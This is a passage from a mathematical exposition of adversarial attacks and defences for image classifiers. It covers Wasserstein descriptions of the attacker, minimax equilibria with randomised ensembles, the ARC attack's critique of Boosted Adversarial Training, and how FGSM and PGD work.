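A policy also moves the data distribution, so we can describe an attack by where the data end up. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest d for which we can turn the first into the second without moving any probability further than d, except on a set of probability zero. For example, let one distribution have equal probability at 0 and 1, and another have equal probability at 0.2 and 1.3. Moving 0 to 0.2 and 1 to 1.3 moves probability by at most 0.3, while swapping the destinations moves some of it by 1.3, so the distance is 0.3.

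The attacker can then choose, for each label, any distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original distribution of inputs with that label. This includes distributions that no deterministic policy can produce. For example, if all the data lie at 0 and ε is 0.3, a deterministic policy must move every input to the same point, so putting half the data at −0.3 and half at 0.3 requires a randomised policy.

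The extra freedom does not raise the loss of a fixed classifier. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a short proof for 0–1 losses, and the same argument works for other losses. If a distribution is within distance ε, some transport plan pairs each original x with a destination x′ at most ε away. The loss at x′ is at most L*(x, y), and averaging over the pairs gives the inequality.

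Frank and Niles-Weed prove the opposite inequality for every Borel loss on ℝ^d. For any tolerance η, a selection theorem gives a universally measurable map that moves each input by at most ε and comes within η of the highest loss. They replace it with a Borel map that differs only on a set of probability zero. The average loss on data moved by this new map is within η of the adversarial risk, so deterministic maps are enough to approach the worst distribution, even for losses that are not upper semicontinuous.

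If a distribution is further than ε from the original, some bounded continuous function has a higher average under it than an attacker with radius ε could achieve. The worst-case averages therefore determine exactly which distributions the attacker can reach.

### The equivalence theorems

Pydi and Jog compare these descriptions of the attacker. Let R_map be the supremum of the average loss over deterministic maps, one for each label, that move inputs by at most ε with probability 1. Let R_random be the supremum over randomised policies with the same limit, and R_dist the supremum over distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε. Then

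R_map ≤ R_random ≤ R_dist.

Every map is also a randomised policy, and a randomised policy that never moves an input by more than ε produces a distribution within distance ε of the original. The theorems give conditions under which the suprema of the expected loss over maps, randomised policies and such distributions all equal the adversarial risk, E[ L*(x, y) ].

Their Theorem 3 covers binary classification with 0–1 loss. The input space must be Polish, which means a complete metric space, such as ordinary n-dimensional space, in which countably many points come arbitrarily close to all the others. If the region the classifier labels positive is a Borel set, and the data distributions are defined on the universally measurable sets, then R_map and R_dist both equal the adversarial risk, and best maps and best distributions exist. The theorem does not require semicontinuity, because every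 loss is either 0 or 1, so a map within 1/2 of the highest loss at every input is already optimal.

Theorem 4 covers general losses and any finite number of classes. Its first part assumes that the loss is upper semi-analytic in the input for every label and parameter setting. This means that, for every number t, the inputs with a loss above t form an analytic set, the image of a Borel set under a continuous function. Under this condition, which all Borel losses satisfy, R_dist equals the adversarial risk. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous in the input for every label and parameter setting, then all four quantities are equal.

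The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states. For any tolerance η, Pydi and Jog construct a map whose loss is within η of the highest before they use upper semicontinuity. R_map therefore equals the adversarial risk under the weaker assumption, and upper semicontinuity is needed only for a best map to exist. The proof that a best map exists also treats closed balls as compact, which is true in n-dimensional space but not in every Polish space.

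Pydi and Jog extend the 0–1 result in n-dimensional space to regions that are only Lebesgue measurable, which means they differ from a Borel set by part of a set with zero volume. Their Theorem 5 shows that R_dist still equals the adversarial risk and that a worst distribution exists, but it does not establish the equality for R_map. The proof uses a general theory of upper probabilities (the highest probability that any distribution in a given set assigns to an event), and this theory does not provide a map that moves the data to the worst distribution.

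If the data distributions have densities, however, Pydi and Jog's summary of results also lists R_map as equal. We can see why by constructing a policy. Let A be the region the attacker wants to reach, and list countably many points of A that come arbitrarily close to every point of A. Any input less than ε from A is also less than ε from a point on the list, and the attacker sends it to the first such point. This policy can miss only inputs exactly ε from A. Pydi and Jog prove that the set of those inputs has zero volume, so it has zero probability under a density.

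| Setting | Condition | Equal to the adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 0–1 loss, Polish space | Borel decision region | R_map and R_dist |
| General loss, Polish space | Loss upper semi-analytic in the input | R_dist |
| General loss, Polish space | Loss also upper semicontinuous in the input | R_map, R_random and R_dist |
| Two classes, 0–1 loss, n-dimensional space | Lebesgue-measurable decision region | R_dist |
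| Two classes, 0–1 loss, n-dimensional space | Lebesgue-measurable region, data with densities | R_map and R_dist |

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the exchange, which they call the interchangeability principle. They show that it depends on two conditions when destinations may be chosen at random. The inputs that have an acceptable destination must form a measurable set, and there must be a rule, possibly random, for choosing destinations. Both conditions hold when the data consist of finitely many points, because every set of inputs then has a probability.

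Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which a distance limit on distributions is looser than the same limit on points. The data lie evenly along the left edge of a square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. They define an artificial distance under which a point on the left edge is 102 from the point directly across and 101 + h from a point across and up or down by h > 0. With a limit of 101, no point can reach the right edge, so the average of the maxima is 0. But the whole left edge can be mapped onto the right edge with no point moving more than 101 + h, for any small h. The distance between the two edge distributions is an infimum, so it is exactly 101, and the worst distribution within the limit has a loss of 1. All distinct points in this space are at least 100 apart, so it is not Polish. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the maxima equals the loss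 of the worst distribution when the space is Polish and the cost function, here the distance, is continuous.

### When one choice limits another

The finite proof relied on the attacker choosing each perturbed point independently. A limit on the average perturbation breaks this condition. For example, a classifier predicts +1 exactly when |x| ≤ 1, and there are two equally likely positive examples at 0.8 and −0.8. Each must move by slightly more than 0.2 to cause an error. If the average movement may not exceed 0.15, a deterministic policy can cause an error on only one of them, for an average 0–1 loss of 1/2.

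A randomised policy does better here, even though the classifier is fixed. It moves one example out every time and the other just under half the time. The average movement is about (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to 0.75. The proof that randomising doesn't help therefore depends on the limit applying to each input separately.

Charging a price for movement, as Sinha and colleagues did, makes the choices independent again. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when interchangeability holds, the worst average loss under a budget ρ > 0 is

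min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E[ sup over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, y) − λ·c(x′, x) ) ] }.

In the example, c is the distance moved, and each input contributes 1 − 0.2λ, or zero if that is negative. For λ between 0 and 5, the expression 0.15λ + 1 − 0.2λ is lowest at λ = 5, where it equals 0.75, which agrees with the randomised policy.

### Universal perturbations and other restricted classes

With the limit again applied at every input, ε = 0.3 and the same two positive examples, a free policy sends 0.8 to 1.1 and −0.8 to −1.1. It fools the classifier on both, and its average loss of 1 equals the adversarial risk. If the attacker instead has to add the same number v to both inputs, moving 0.8 past 1 requires v > 0.2 and moving −0.8 past −1 requires v < −0.2. No single v does both, so the best average loss is 1/2. Drawing v at random does not help, because each draw fools the classifier on at most one of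 the two.

A single change that an attacker adds to every input is a universal perturbation. For images, it might be one faint pattern that causes errors on many different photographs. It suits an attacker who cannot compute a new change for each input, such as someone who sticks a patterned transparent film over a camera lens. If every input allows the same set of shifts, then

max over v of E[ L(θ, x + v, y) ] ≤ E[ max over v of L(θ, x + v, y) ].

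The attacker on the left has to choose v before seeing the input.

The gap between the two sides can be very large when the input has many dimensions. Suppose x has 100 coordinates and the classifier predicts +1 when all of them lie between −1 and 1. Take the 200 positive examples that have one coordinate equal to 0.8 or −0.8 and the rest zero, and let the ℓ2 radius be 0.3. A free policy fools the classifier on all 200. A universal perturbation fools it on an example only if it moves that example's nonzero coordinate more than 0.2 further from zero. Moving three coordinates by more than 0.2 would require a length of more than 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35, so a universal perturbation can succeed on at most two examples. The classifier is therefore 99% accurate under the best universal perturbation and 0% accurate under the best free policy.

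The gap also depends on whether the policy receives the label. Against the earlier linear classifier, without clipping, one shift per label is as effective as a separate shift for each input. A single shift for all inputs is less effective, because the shift that lowers the margin of every positive example by 0.9 at radius 0.3 raises the margin of every negative example by the same amount.

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives a condition on the set of functions that avoids this gap. It uses a standard lemma for exchanging an expectation with a minimum, which applies to a maximum after a change of sign. The lemma requires the space of functions to be "decomposable", which means that if we take any function in the space and replace its values on any measurable set of inputs with those of any bounded measurable function, the result is still in the space.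 The set of shared shifts is not decomposable. For example, a rule that adds 0.3 to the input 0.8 and subtracts 0.3 from −0.8 combines two shared shifts but is not itself a shared shift.

The policies that one neural network can represent usually fail it too. Let Π be the policy class. The restricted-class gap is

E[ L*(x, y) ] − sup over π in Π of R(θ, π),

and it is never negative when every policy in Π respects S(x). An attack from a restricted class can therefore show that a classifier is vulnerable, but its failure leaves open whether a free policy would succeed.

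Limiting how steep the policy may be is enough to create a gap. The earlier classifier with the interval |x| ≤ 1 shows this when positive examples are spread evenly over that interval and the radius is 1.1. A free policy can make the classifier get every example wrong by moving inputs from 0 upwards to the right by 1.1 and the rest to the left by 1.1. Inputs below −0.1 can leave the interval only on the left, and inputs above 0.1 only on the right. A continuous policy that succeeds on both sides must therefore have outputs that pass from −1 to 1 for some inputs in between, and it fails on those inputs. If its slope is at most 10, they cover a length of at least 0.2, or at least 10% of the data, so the best average loss is 0.9. With a slope limit of 100, it would be 0.99. With no limit on the slope, continuous policies can bring the average loss arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach it.

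### What the policy form adds to the plain maximum

The maximum at each input gives the adversarial risk of one classifier. A policy also gives a new data distribution, and testing classifiers on it produces lower bounds on adversarial risk that hold for all of them. In the toy problem from the background section, negative examples lay at 0 and 1 and positive ones at 2 and 3, and the attacker could move inputs by up to 0.6. A policy can move both 1 and 2 to 1.5 and leave the other two inputs alone. Half of the data then lie at 1.5, with the two labels equally common, so any deterministic classifier, whether or not it is a threshold rule, misclassifies at least a quarter of the data and has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

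For two classes, Pydi and Jog, and Frank and Niles-Weed, show that the best bound of this kind equals the lowest attainable adversarial risk, provided the attacker may choose any distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses these results to express the adversarial risk point by point. Once the attacker's distributions are fixed, the best prediction at each point depends only on how common the two labels are there.

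Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that certain attacks are as strong as possible against every function that minimises their adversarial surrogate risk, which replaces 0–1 loss with a loss that is easier to optimise. They suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since a best attack would then depend more on the data distribution than on the particular model. This explanation is plausible for networks close to the optimum, but the theorem does not cover networks far from it, including those trained without an attacker.

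In game theory, a policy π is the attacker's strategy, and R(θ, π) is the payoff for each pair of choices. Treating the policy as a separate variable lets us ask what happens when the attacker has to choose π before the classifier chooses θ. We couldn't ask this if the attacker were expressed only as a maximum taken for a given θ.

A network can also learn a policy. A search for the worst point in S(x) has to start again for each input, while a network trained on one set of inputs can produce perturbations for others in a single pass. The average loss its perturbations cause is a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and the shortfall includes the restricted-class gap and any error left by training.

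## When the attacker or the classifier should randomise

Whether randomising helps depends on who moves first and what the other side can see. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker moves last and can see the finished classifier. The defender, who chooses the classifier, can make the attacker's task harder by keeping several classifiers and drawing one at random for each input. The attacker may then know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. In other cases, the attacker has to move first. For example, someone who prints a sticker for a road sign or publishes a set of altered images gives the defender a chance to retrain against that attack.

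An attacker who moves last needs only a deterministic policy, even if the defender chooses a classifier at random. If the attacker commits first, a randomised policy may be necessary, because the defender could otherwise predict exactly how the attacker will perturb each input.

A mixture is a collection of classifiers θ₁, …, θ_M together with the probabilities α₁, …, α_M of drawing them. Its adversarial risk is

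E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ( α₁L(θ₁, x′, y) + … + α_M L(θ_M, x′, y) ) ].

The attacker must choose one altered input before the classifier is drawn from the mixture. If no point of S(x) fools every classifier in the mixture, the attacker can fool only some of them, which is why a mixture can do better than any of its members.

This advantage depends on the draw staying hidden. An attacker who learns which classifier the system has drawn can tailor the altered input to it. The risk is then the weighted average of the members' own adversarial risks, which is never below the best member's risk. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If the system makes a new draw each time, an altered input that is misclassified half the time will succeed at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

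### An example where both sides toss a coin

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the three orders of play with inputs on a line and a radius of 1. Half of the examples are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The defender has two classifiers. Classifier A predicts "positive" below −1/2, and classifier B predicts "positive" above 1/2. Without an attacker, each classifier gets one of the two positive groups wrong, so its error rate is 1/4.

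An attacker who faces only A can move the negative examples from 0 to −1, where A classifies them as positive, and the positive examples from −1 to 0, where A classifies them as negative. A already misclassifies the examples at 1, so its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, B's adversarial risk is also 1.

Suppose the defender instead tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B for each input. The attacker can still defeat both classifiers on every positive example by moving it to 0, where both predict "negative". But the attacker can fool A on a negative example only by moving it left, and B only by moving it right, so the attack works half the time. The adversarial risk falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A biased coin would be worse for the defender, since the attacker would target the classifier that is more likely to be chosen.

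The choice of policy matters more if the attacker has to commit first. In each row of the table, the attacker moves all the positive examples to 0, and the rows differ in what the attacker does with the negative ones.

| Negative examples at 0 | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move to −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All move to 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Each moves to −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

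A defender who knows that every negative example will move to 1 can use A and cut the loss to 1/2. Any deterministic policy has the same problem, because it sends all the negative examples to one point, and no single point makes both classifiers misclassify them. The coin toss guarantees the attacker a loss of 3/4 whether the defender uses A, B or a mixture of the two.

When the attacker and the classifier both randomise, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Their strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, which is "mixed" if either player randomises and "pure" if neither does.

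The result depends heavily on the defender having only A and B. Meunier and colleagues do not work out the game with all classifiers allowed, but its value is easy to calculate. A classifier that always predicts "negative" gets only the positive half wrong, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. This is lower than the risk of the best mixture of A and B. The attacker can guarantee a risk of 1/2 by moving every example to 0, where the two labels are equally common. The value of the unrestricted game is therefore 1/2, and neither side needs to randomise.

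### Why randomising on both sides closes the gap

Moving last is never a disadvantage. Let V_first be the highest loss that an attacker can guarantee by committing first to a randomised policy. Let V_mix be the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture, and V_det the lowest adversarial risk of any single classifier. Then

V_first ≤ V_mix ≤ V_det.

With only A and B available, these values are 3/4, 3/4 and 1. Meunier and colleagues prove that the first two are always equal under fairly broad conditions:

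inf over μ of max over Q of E[ L(θ, x, y) ] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Here the defender draws the classifier θ from the distribution μ, and Q is the distribution of the altered data (x, y). The attacker may choose any Q that a randomised policy can produce by moving each input by at most ε without changing its label.

The theorem uses the same conditions on the input space and the loss as the earlier result for a deterministic best response. It also requires the space of classifier parameters to be Polish and the loss to be uniformly bounded over all inputs and parameters. Cross-entropy over unrestricted parameters does not meet the last condition, because it grows without limit as the probability on the correct class approaches zero. Applying the theorem to cross-entropy therefore requires capping the loss or limiting the parameters.

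A best Q always exists. A best mixture of classifiers exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that the loss at a point is never higher than the values it approaches as nearby parameters converge to that point. The 0–1 loss with ties counted as errors generally fails this last condition, so for networks the theorem may guarantee only mixtures that are arbitrarily close to optimal. If the defender has a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

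The proof relies on the expected loss being linear in the defender's probabilities and linear in Q. The attacker can blend two randomised policies into another by tossing a coin to decide which to follow, so the available distributions Q form a convex set, as minimax theorems typically require. The deterministic policies do not form a convex set, since an even blend of "move 0 to −1" and "move 0 to 1" is not deterministic.

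A defender who moves last does not need to randomise. Against a fixed Q, the loss of a mixture is an average of its members' losses, so some member does at least as well as the mixture.

A single classifier is sometimes enough even when the defender moves first. Meunier and colleagues prove this for the case where the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. Averaging the parameters of a mixture's members then gives one classifier whose loss is no higher than the mixture's at any input. Cross-entropy is convex in the parameters of a linear classifier, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. A single classifier is also enough if the classes are far enough apart.

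Their simulation used 1,000 points, with negative examples scattered around the origin and positive ones around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). They looked for the best mixture of ten random linear classifiers and found that it had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier only when the ℓ2 radius was above 2. At that radius, the attacker can move the centres of neighbouring clusters, which are 3 apart, to the same point, so even a much more flexible defender would make many errors.

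### A pure equilibrium with unrestricted classifiers

In the two-class case, randomising the classifier no longer helps if the defender may choose any decision region. Pydi and Jog prove this for 0–1 loss in n-dimensional space, where the defender may label any Lebesgue-measurable region positive. They show that V_first = V_det and that both sides have an optimal strategy. Since V_mix lies between these values, no mixture can do better than the best single classifier.

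When the two classes are equally common, they also show that the value is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest share of examples left unpaired when positive examples are paired with negative ones at most 2ε away. This is because the attacker can move both members of each pair to the point halfway between them. In the earlier toy problem with a radius of 0.6, only the examples at 1 and 2 are close enough to pair, so D is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/4, as before.

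Pydi and Jog extend the equality to Polish spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. In these spaces they guarantee strategies arbitrarily close to optimal, but not an optimal decision region. They leave open whether the equilibrium results extend to more than two classes.

They call the attacker's choice pure because it is a single pair of distributions, one for each label. Producing that pair may still require a randomised policy. Suppose the radius is 1, half of the data are negative examples at 0, and a quarter are positive examples at each of −2 and 2. The attacker can move the positive examples to −1 and 1 and send each negative example to one of the same two points with equal probability. Both labels are then equally common at each point, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2. This attack is optimal because a classifier that always predicts "negative" has an error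 rate of exactly 1/2 under any attack.

A deterministic policy cannot split the examples at 0. It can, for example, move them all to 1, where a quarter of the data has the opposite label, but the defender can then limit its errors to that quarter. The highest error rate a deterministic policy can guarantee is therefore 1/4, and no equilibrium of this game uses one. A deterministic policy that is best against one fixed classifier can also be a poor commitment. Leaving every input in place is a best response to the constant classifier, but a defender who expected it could switch to a classifier that makes no errors.

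The attacker needs randomness here because so much probability lies at one point. If the negative examples were spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, the attacker could send the left half to −1 and the right half to 1. That policy is deterministic and guarantees 1/2, because the input's position replaces the coin flip.

### Charging the attacker for each change

Pinot and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since they prove that their game has no pure equilibrium. Their attacker works within the same kind of distance limit but also pays for making changes. The attacker's payoff is

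R(θ, π) − λ·Ω(π), with λ between 0 and 1.

They consider two versions of Ω. The mass penalty is the share of examples the attacker moves, which could represent a limit on queries to the classifier. The norm penalty is the average Euclidean distance moved.

With either penalty, the attacker no longer perturbs examples that the classifier already gets wrong or that cannot reach the wrong side of the boundary. A best response moves each remaining example to any reachable point on the wrong side under the mass penalty, and to the nearest such point under the norm penalty. The attacker benefits from each move because it gains 1 from the error, while the penalty is at most λ under the mass penalty and λε under the norm penalty, and both λ and ε are below 1.

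To see what the penalty changes, suppose the negative and positive examples are normally distributed with means −1 and 1, both with standard deviation 1. The classes are equally common, the radius is 0.5, and the classifier predicts "positive" above 0. Without a penalty, the attacker can shift every negative example up by 0.5 and every positive one down by 0.5. The means become −0.5 and 0.5, so 0 is still the best threshold. This is a pure equilibrium, with an error rate of 0.309. Pinot and colleagues describe such an equilibrium but regard it as pathological, because the attacker makes many pointless moves.

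Under the mass penalty, however small λ is, the attacker moves only the positive examples between 0 and 0.5 and the negative ones between −0.5 and 0, leaving none of them in their original interval. The defender's best reply is to swap the predictions on these two intervals, which reduces the error rate under this attack from 0.309 to 0.067. But a new attack on the swapped classifier can raise its error rate to 0.5. Pinot and colleagues prove that every classifier in their game has this kind of instability, assuming that both labels can occur anywhere in the input space.

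Pydi and Jog attribute the conflict to the penalty, which they describe as replacing the distance limit, but Pinot and colleagues keep the limit and add the penalty. The conflict is also small when λ is small. In the example, an attacker who still shifts every point does at most λ worse than the best response, and the penalty does not affect the defender's choice. The original pair of strategies is therefore still an equilibrium to within λ. With λ = 0.001, neither side can gain more than 0.001 by changing strategy.

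Pinot and colleagues conclude from their theorem that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, and that an attack designed to work against every classifier is never optimal against a particular one. When λ is small, however, the differences may be tiny.

The penalty also makes randomising the classifier worthwhile in their theory. Under the mass penalty, they take any classifier, find a best attack on it, then find the best classifier against that attack. They prove that a mixture of the two classifiers has a lower penalised risk than the original alone when it draws the original with a probability below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

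In the normal example with λ = 0.1, using the original classifier with probability 0.95 and the swapped one with probability 0.05 lowers the penalised risk from 0.294 to 0.281. The attacker could move positive examples from between 0.5 and 1 into the swapped interval, but this would fool the system only 5% of the time, which is too little to justify the penalty of 0.1. Without the penalty, the attacker would move them, and the mixture's adversarial risk would be 0.311, slightly worse than the original's 0.309.

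### Randomised ensembles on images

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training, on this theorem. It trains one network adversarially, creates adversarial examples against that network, and trains a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. In their experiments, the system chose the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

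On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the single network.

The attack was an adaptive version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss and returns to S(x) whenever a step leaves it. The adaptive version follows the gradient of the mixture's average loss. This attack seems to have been too weak. If the first network was as robust as the single one, attacking only the first network would have reduced the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2, or about 0.54, even if the second network classified every altered image correctly. The reported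 accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.55.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found the cause. They call an attack consistent if it always finds a permitted change that fools at least one member of a mixture when such a change exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. They used mixtures of linear classifiers to prove that adaptive PGD is inconsistent. For these mixtures, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors, so the attack works as if against a single averaged classifier, which may not be in the mixture.

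Suppose a positive example lies at (0, 0) and the ℓ2 radius is 1. One classifier has the score x₁ + 0.9 and the other x₂ + 0.9, and the defender draws each half the time. Moving to (−1, 0) makes the first score −0.1, so it fools the system half the time. Following the gradient of the average loss instead leads diagonally to about (−0.71, −0.71), where both scores are still 0.19 and neither classifier is wrong. Yet the average cross-entropy loss is higher there, at 0.60 compared with 0.54, so searching harder for the highest average loss does not help. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same on CIFAR-10, where ten random restarts left the measured accuracy of one mixture slightly higher, at 62.95% instead of 61.10%.

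Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current perturbation to cross it, but discards the adjustment if the mixture's expected accuracy rises. They proved that ARC is consistent for mixtures of two-class linear classifiers. For neural networks, ARC uses linear approximations and repeats the process in small steps, without that guarantee.

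They then trained new networks by the method of Pinot and colleagues and compared the two attacks. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
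| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

In every row, the mixture seems better than the single network under adaptive PGD and worse under ARC. The single network was tested with ordinary PGD, so some of the remaining difference could come from the choice of attack. But Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing the adversarially trained network, tested every setting with ARC, and found that always using that network gave the best result.

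The simple check is more reliable for these mixtures because their first member is the single network in the table. That member is used about 90% of the time, so attacking it alone would reduce the ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy to at most about 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or 51%, even if the other member were always right. The accuracy reported under Adaptive PGD was 61%. These results do not re-test the network that Pinot and colleagues trained, but they leave little reason to trust the 0.55 reported for it.

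The same flaw affected other mixtures. Three networks trained to have different weaknesses each resisted about 87% of attacks designed for the others. An even mixture of them was 43.36% accurate under adaptive PGD but only 14.88% accurate under ARC.

Meunier and colleagues had reported a smaller improvement from training mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Their mixtures were more than 1 percentage point better than one adversarially trained network, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Their attacks were also versions of PGD adapted to mixtures, so the true improvement may be smaller.

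### When a mixture helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two classifiers under 0–1 loss. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks. Let p be the probability of drawing an input on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same altered input. A mixture is better than both members exactly when

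p > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture then draws each classifier half the time, and its risk is (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier.

If the two classifiers are used with probabilities α₁ and α₂, an input contributes 1 to the risk when one altered version fools both, and max(α₁, α₂) when the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. It contributes α₁ or α₂ when the attacker can fool only the corresponding classifier, and 0 when the attacker can fool neither. The total risk is therefore linear in α₁ on each side of 1/2, so it reaches its lowest value at 0, 1/2 or 1. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, η₁ = η₂ = 1 and p = 1/2, so the formula gives 3/4.

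This also explains why Boosted Adversarial Training fails. The second network is trained without an attacker of its own, and Dbouk and Shanbhag take its adversarial risk to be 1. No mixture of the two networks can then have a risk below the smaller of η₁ and 1/2. For ResNet-20, η₁ is at least 0.54, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The theorem also implies that drawing one network with probability 0.9 cannot be the unique best choice, since only an even draw or a single network can be.

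For M classifiers with adversarial risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the adversarial risk of any mixture is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, …, η_M/M and at most η_M. Mixing two classifiers with risks of 0.5 each could reduce the risk to 0.25 at best, if the attacker could never fool both at once. In practice, the reduction tends to be small because adversarial examples for one network often fool another. A mixture is never worse than its worst member, but a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores has no such guarantee.

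The condition suggests training members that are all robust but have different weak points. Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network and adds others one at a time, training each new one on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. They tested it with ARC on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. A mixture of five ResNet-20 networks had a robust accuracy of 47.35%, compared with 41.99% for a single network, and a mixture of four ResNet-18 networks had 52.13%, compared with 48.72%.

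Much of this gain does not require the new method. Drawing at random from networks given ordinary adversarial training from different starting values gave 45.77% and 51.43%. The randomised ensemble was also no more robust than a deterministic one. Four ResNet-18 networks trained to work together, with their scores averaged, reached almost the same figure, 52.15%. The main practical advantage of the random draw in these experiments was that it ran one network per image instead of four, which took a quarter of the computation.

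A randomised classifier can give the same input different labels on different occasions, which may be unacceptable for an important decision. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, present a general procedure for making a randomised classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. They applied it to a defence based on random filters and report that the defence became more robust against various attacks.

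## Computing an approximate policy

The best policy for a linear classifier has a one-line formula. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network, so the attacker uses an algorithm that takes one labelled input, searches S(x) and returns a single point. This algorithm is the policy, even though nobody lists its values for all inputs. The average loss it causes may be well below the adversarial risk.

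Most of these algorithms use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For an image, the gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass then computes the derivatives layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure to get derivatives with respect to θ.

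### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes one gradient and takes one step:

π(x, y) = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every value moves by the full radius, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Clipping then brings any invalid pixel values back into range. The rule comes from treating the loss as linear in the change δ = x′ − x:

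L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best change is then the one found earlier for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of −yw. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is a step of length ε in the direction of the gradient.

Because a neural network's loss is curved, a full-length step can overshoot the maximum. For example, suppose an input has a single value and the loss is 1 − 20(δ − 0.1)², with |δ| ≤ 0.3. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.8 and its slope is 4, so the method steps to δ = 0.3. This step is in the right direction but goes past the peak at δ = 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.2, lower than with no attack.

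One step is often enough against a network with no robust training. Mądry and colleagues report that a one-step attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They also found that at small radii the loss is often close enough to linear that one-step and multi-step attacks reach nearby points. Curvature matters more at large radii. Networks trained against one-step attacks can also look robust when they are not, a problem the next section covers.

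### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used on the mixtures in the previous section, recomputes the gradient after each short step. It starts from a point x⁰ in S(x) and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Proj returns the nearest point of S(x). The name refers to descent on minus the loss, so the attack climbs the loss itself.

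For an ℓ∞ limit, projection clips each value to its permitted interval. With a radius of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 and keeps rising goes through 122, 124 and 126 to 128, and projection then cancels every further increase. For an ℓ2 ball without pixel limits, projection shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than ε.

Two misprints could mislead someone coding this from the papers. The formula in Mądry and colleagues evaluates the gradient at the original x instead of the current point xᵗ. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, write the projection with a maximum instead of a minimum, which would enlarge every small perturbation to at least ε.

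In the one-value example, steps of 0.05 from δ = 0 reach 0.05, where the loss is 0.95, and then 0.1, where it is 1. The slope there is zero, so the attack stays at the maximum. Other step sizes can miss this maximum because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the steps do not get shorter near a peak. With α = 0.04, the attack eventually alternates between 0.08 and 0.12, with a loss of 0.992 at both. With α = 0.2, it alternates between 0 and 0.2, and the loss never rises above its original 0.8. A sensible implementation therefore records the loss at every step and returns the best point found, including the starting point.

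The steps must also be long enough in total for a value to reach the edge of the ball. From the centre, this means the step size times the number of steps must be at least ε. A random start can place a value at the wrong edge, 2ε from where it should go. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 at a radius of 8, so a value could travel 14 when it might need to travel 16. Their hardest test used 20 steps, enough to cover the full distance.

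### Starting points and restarts

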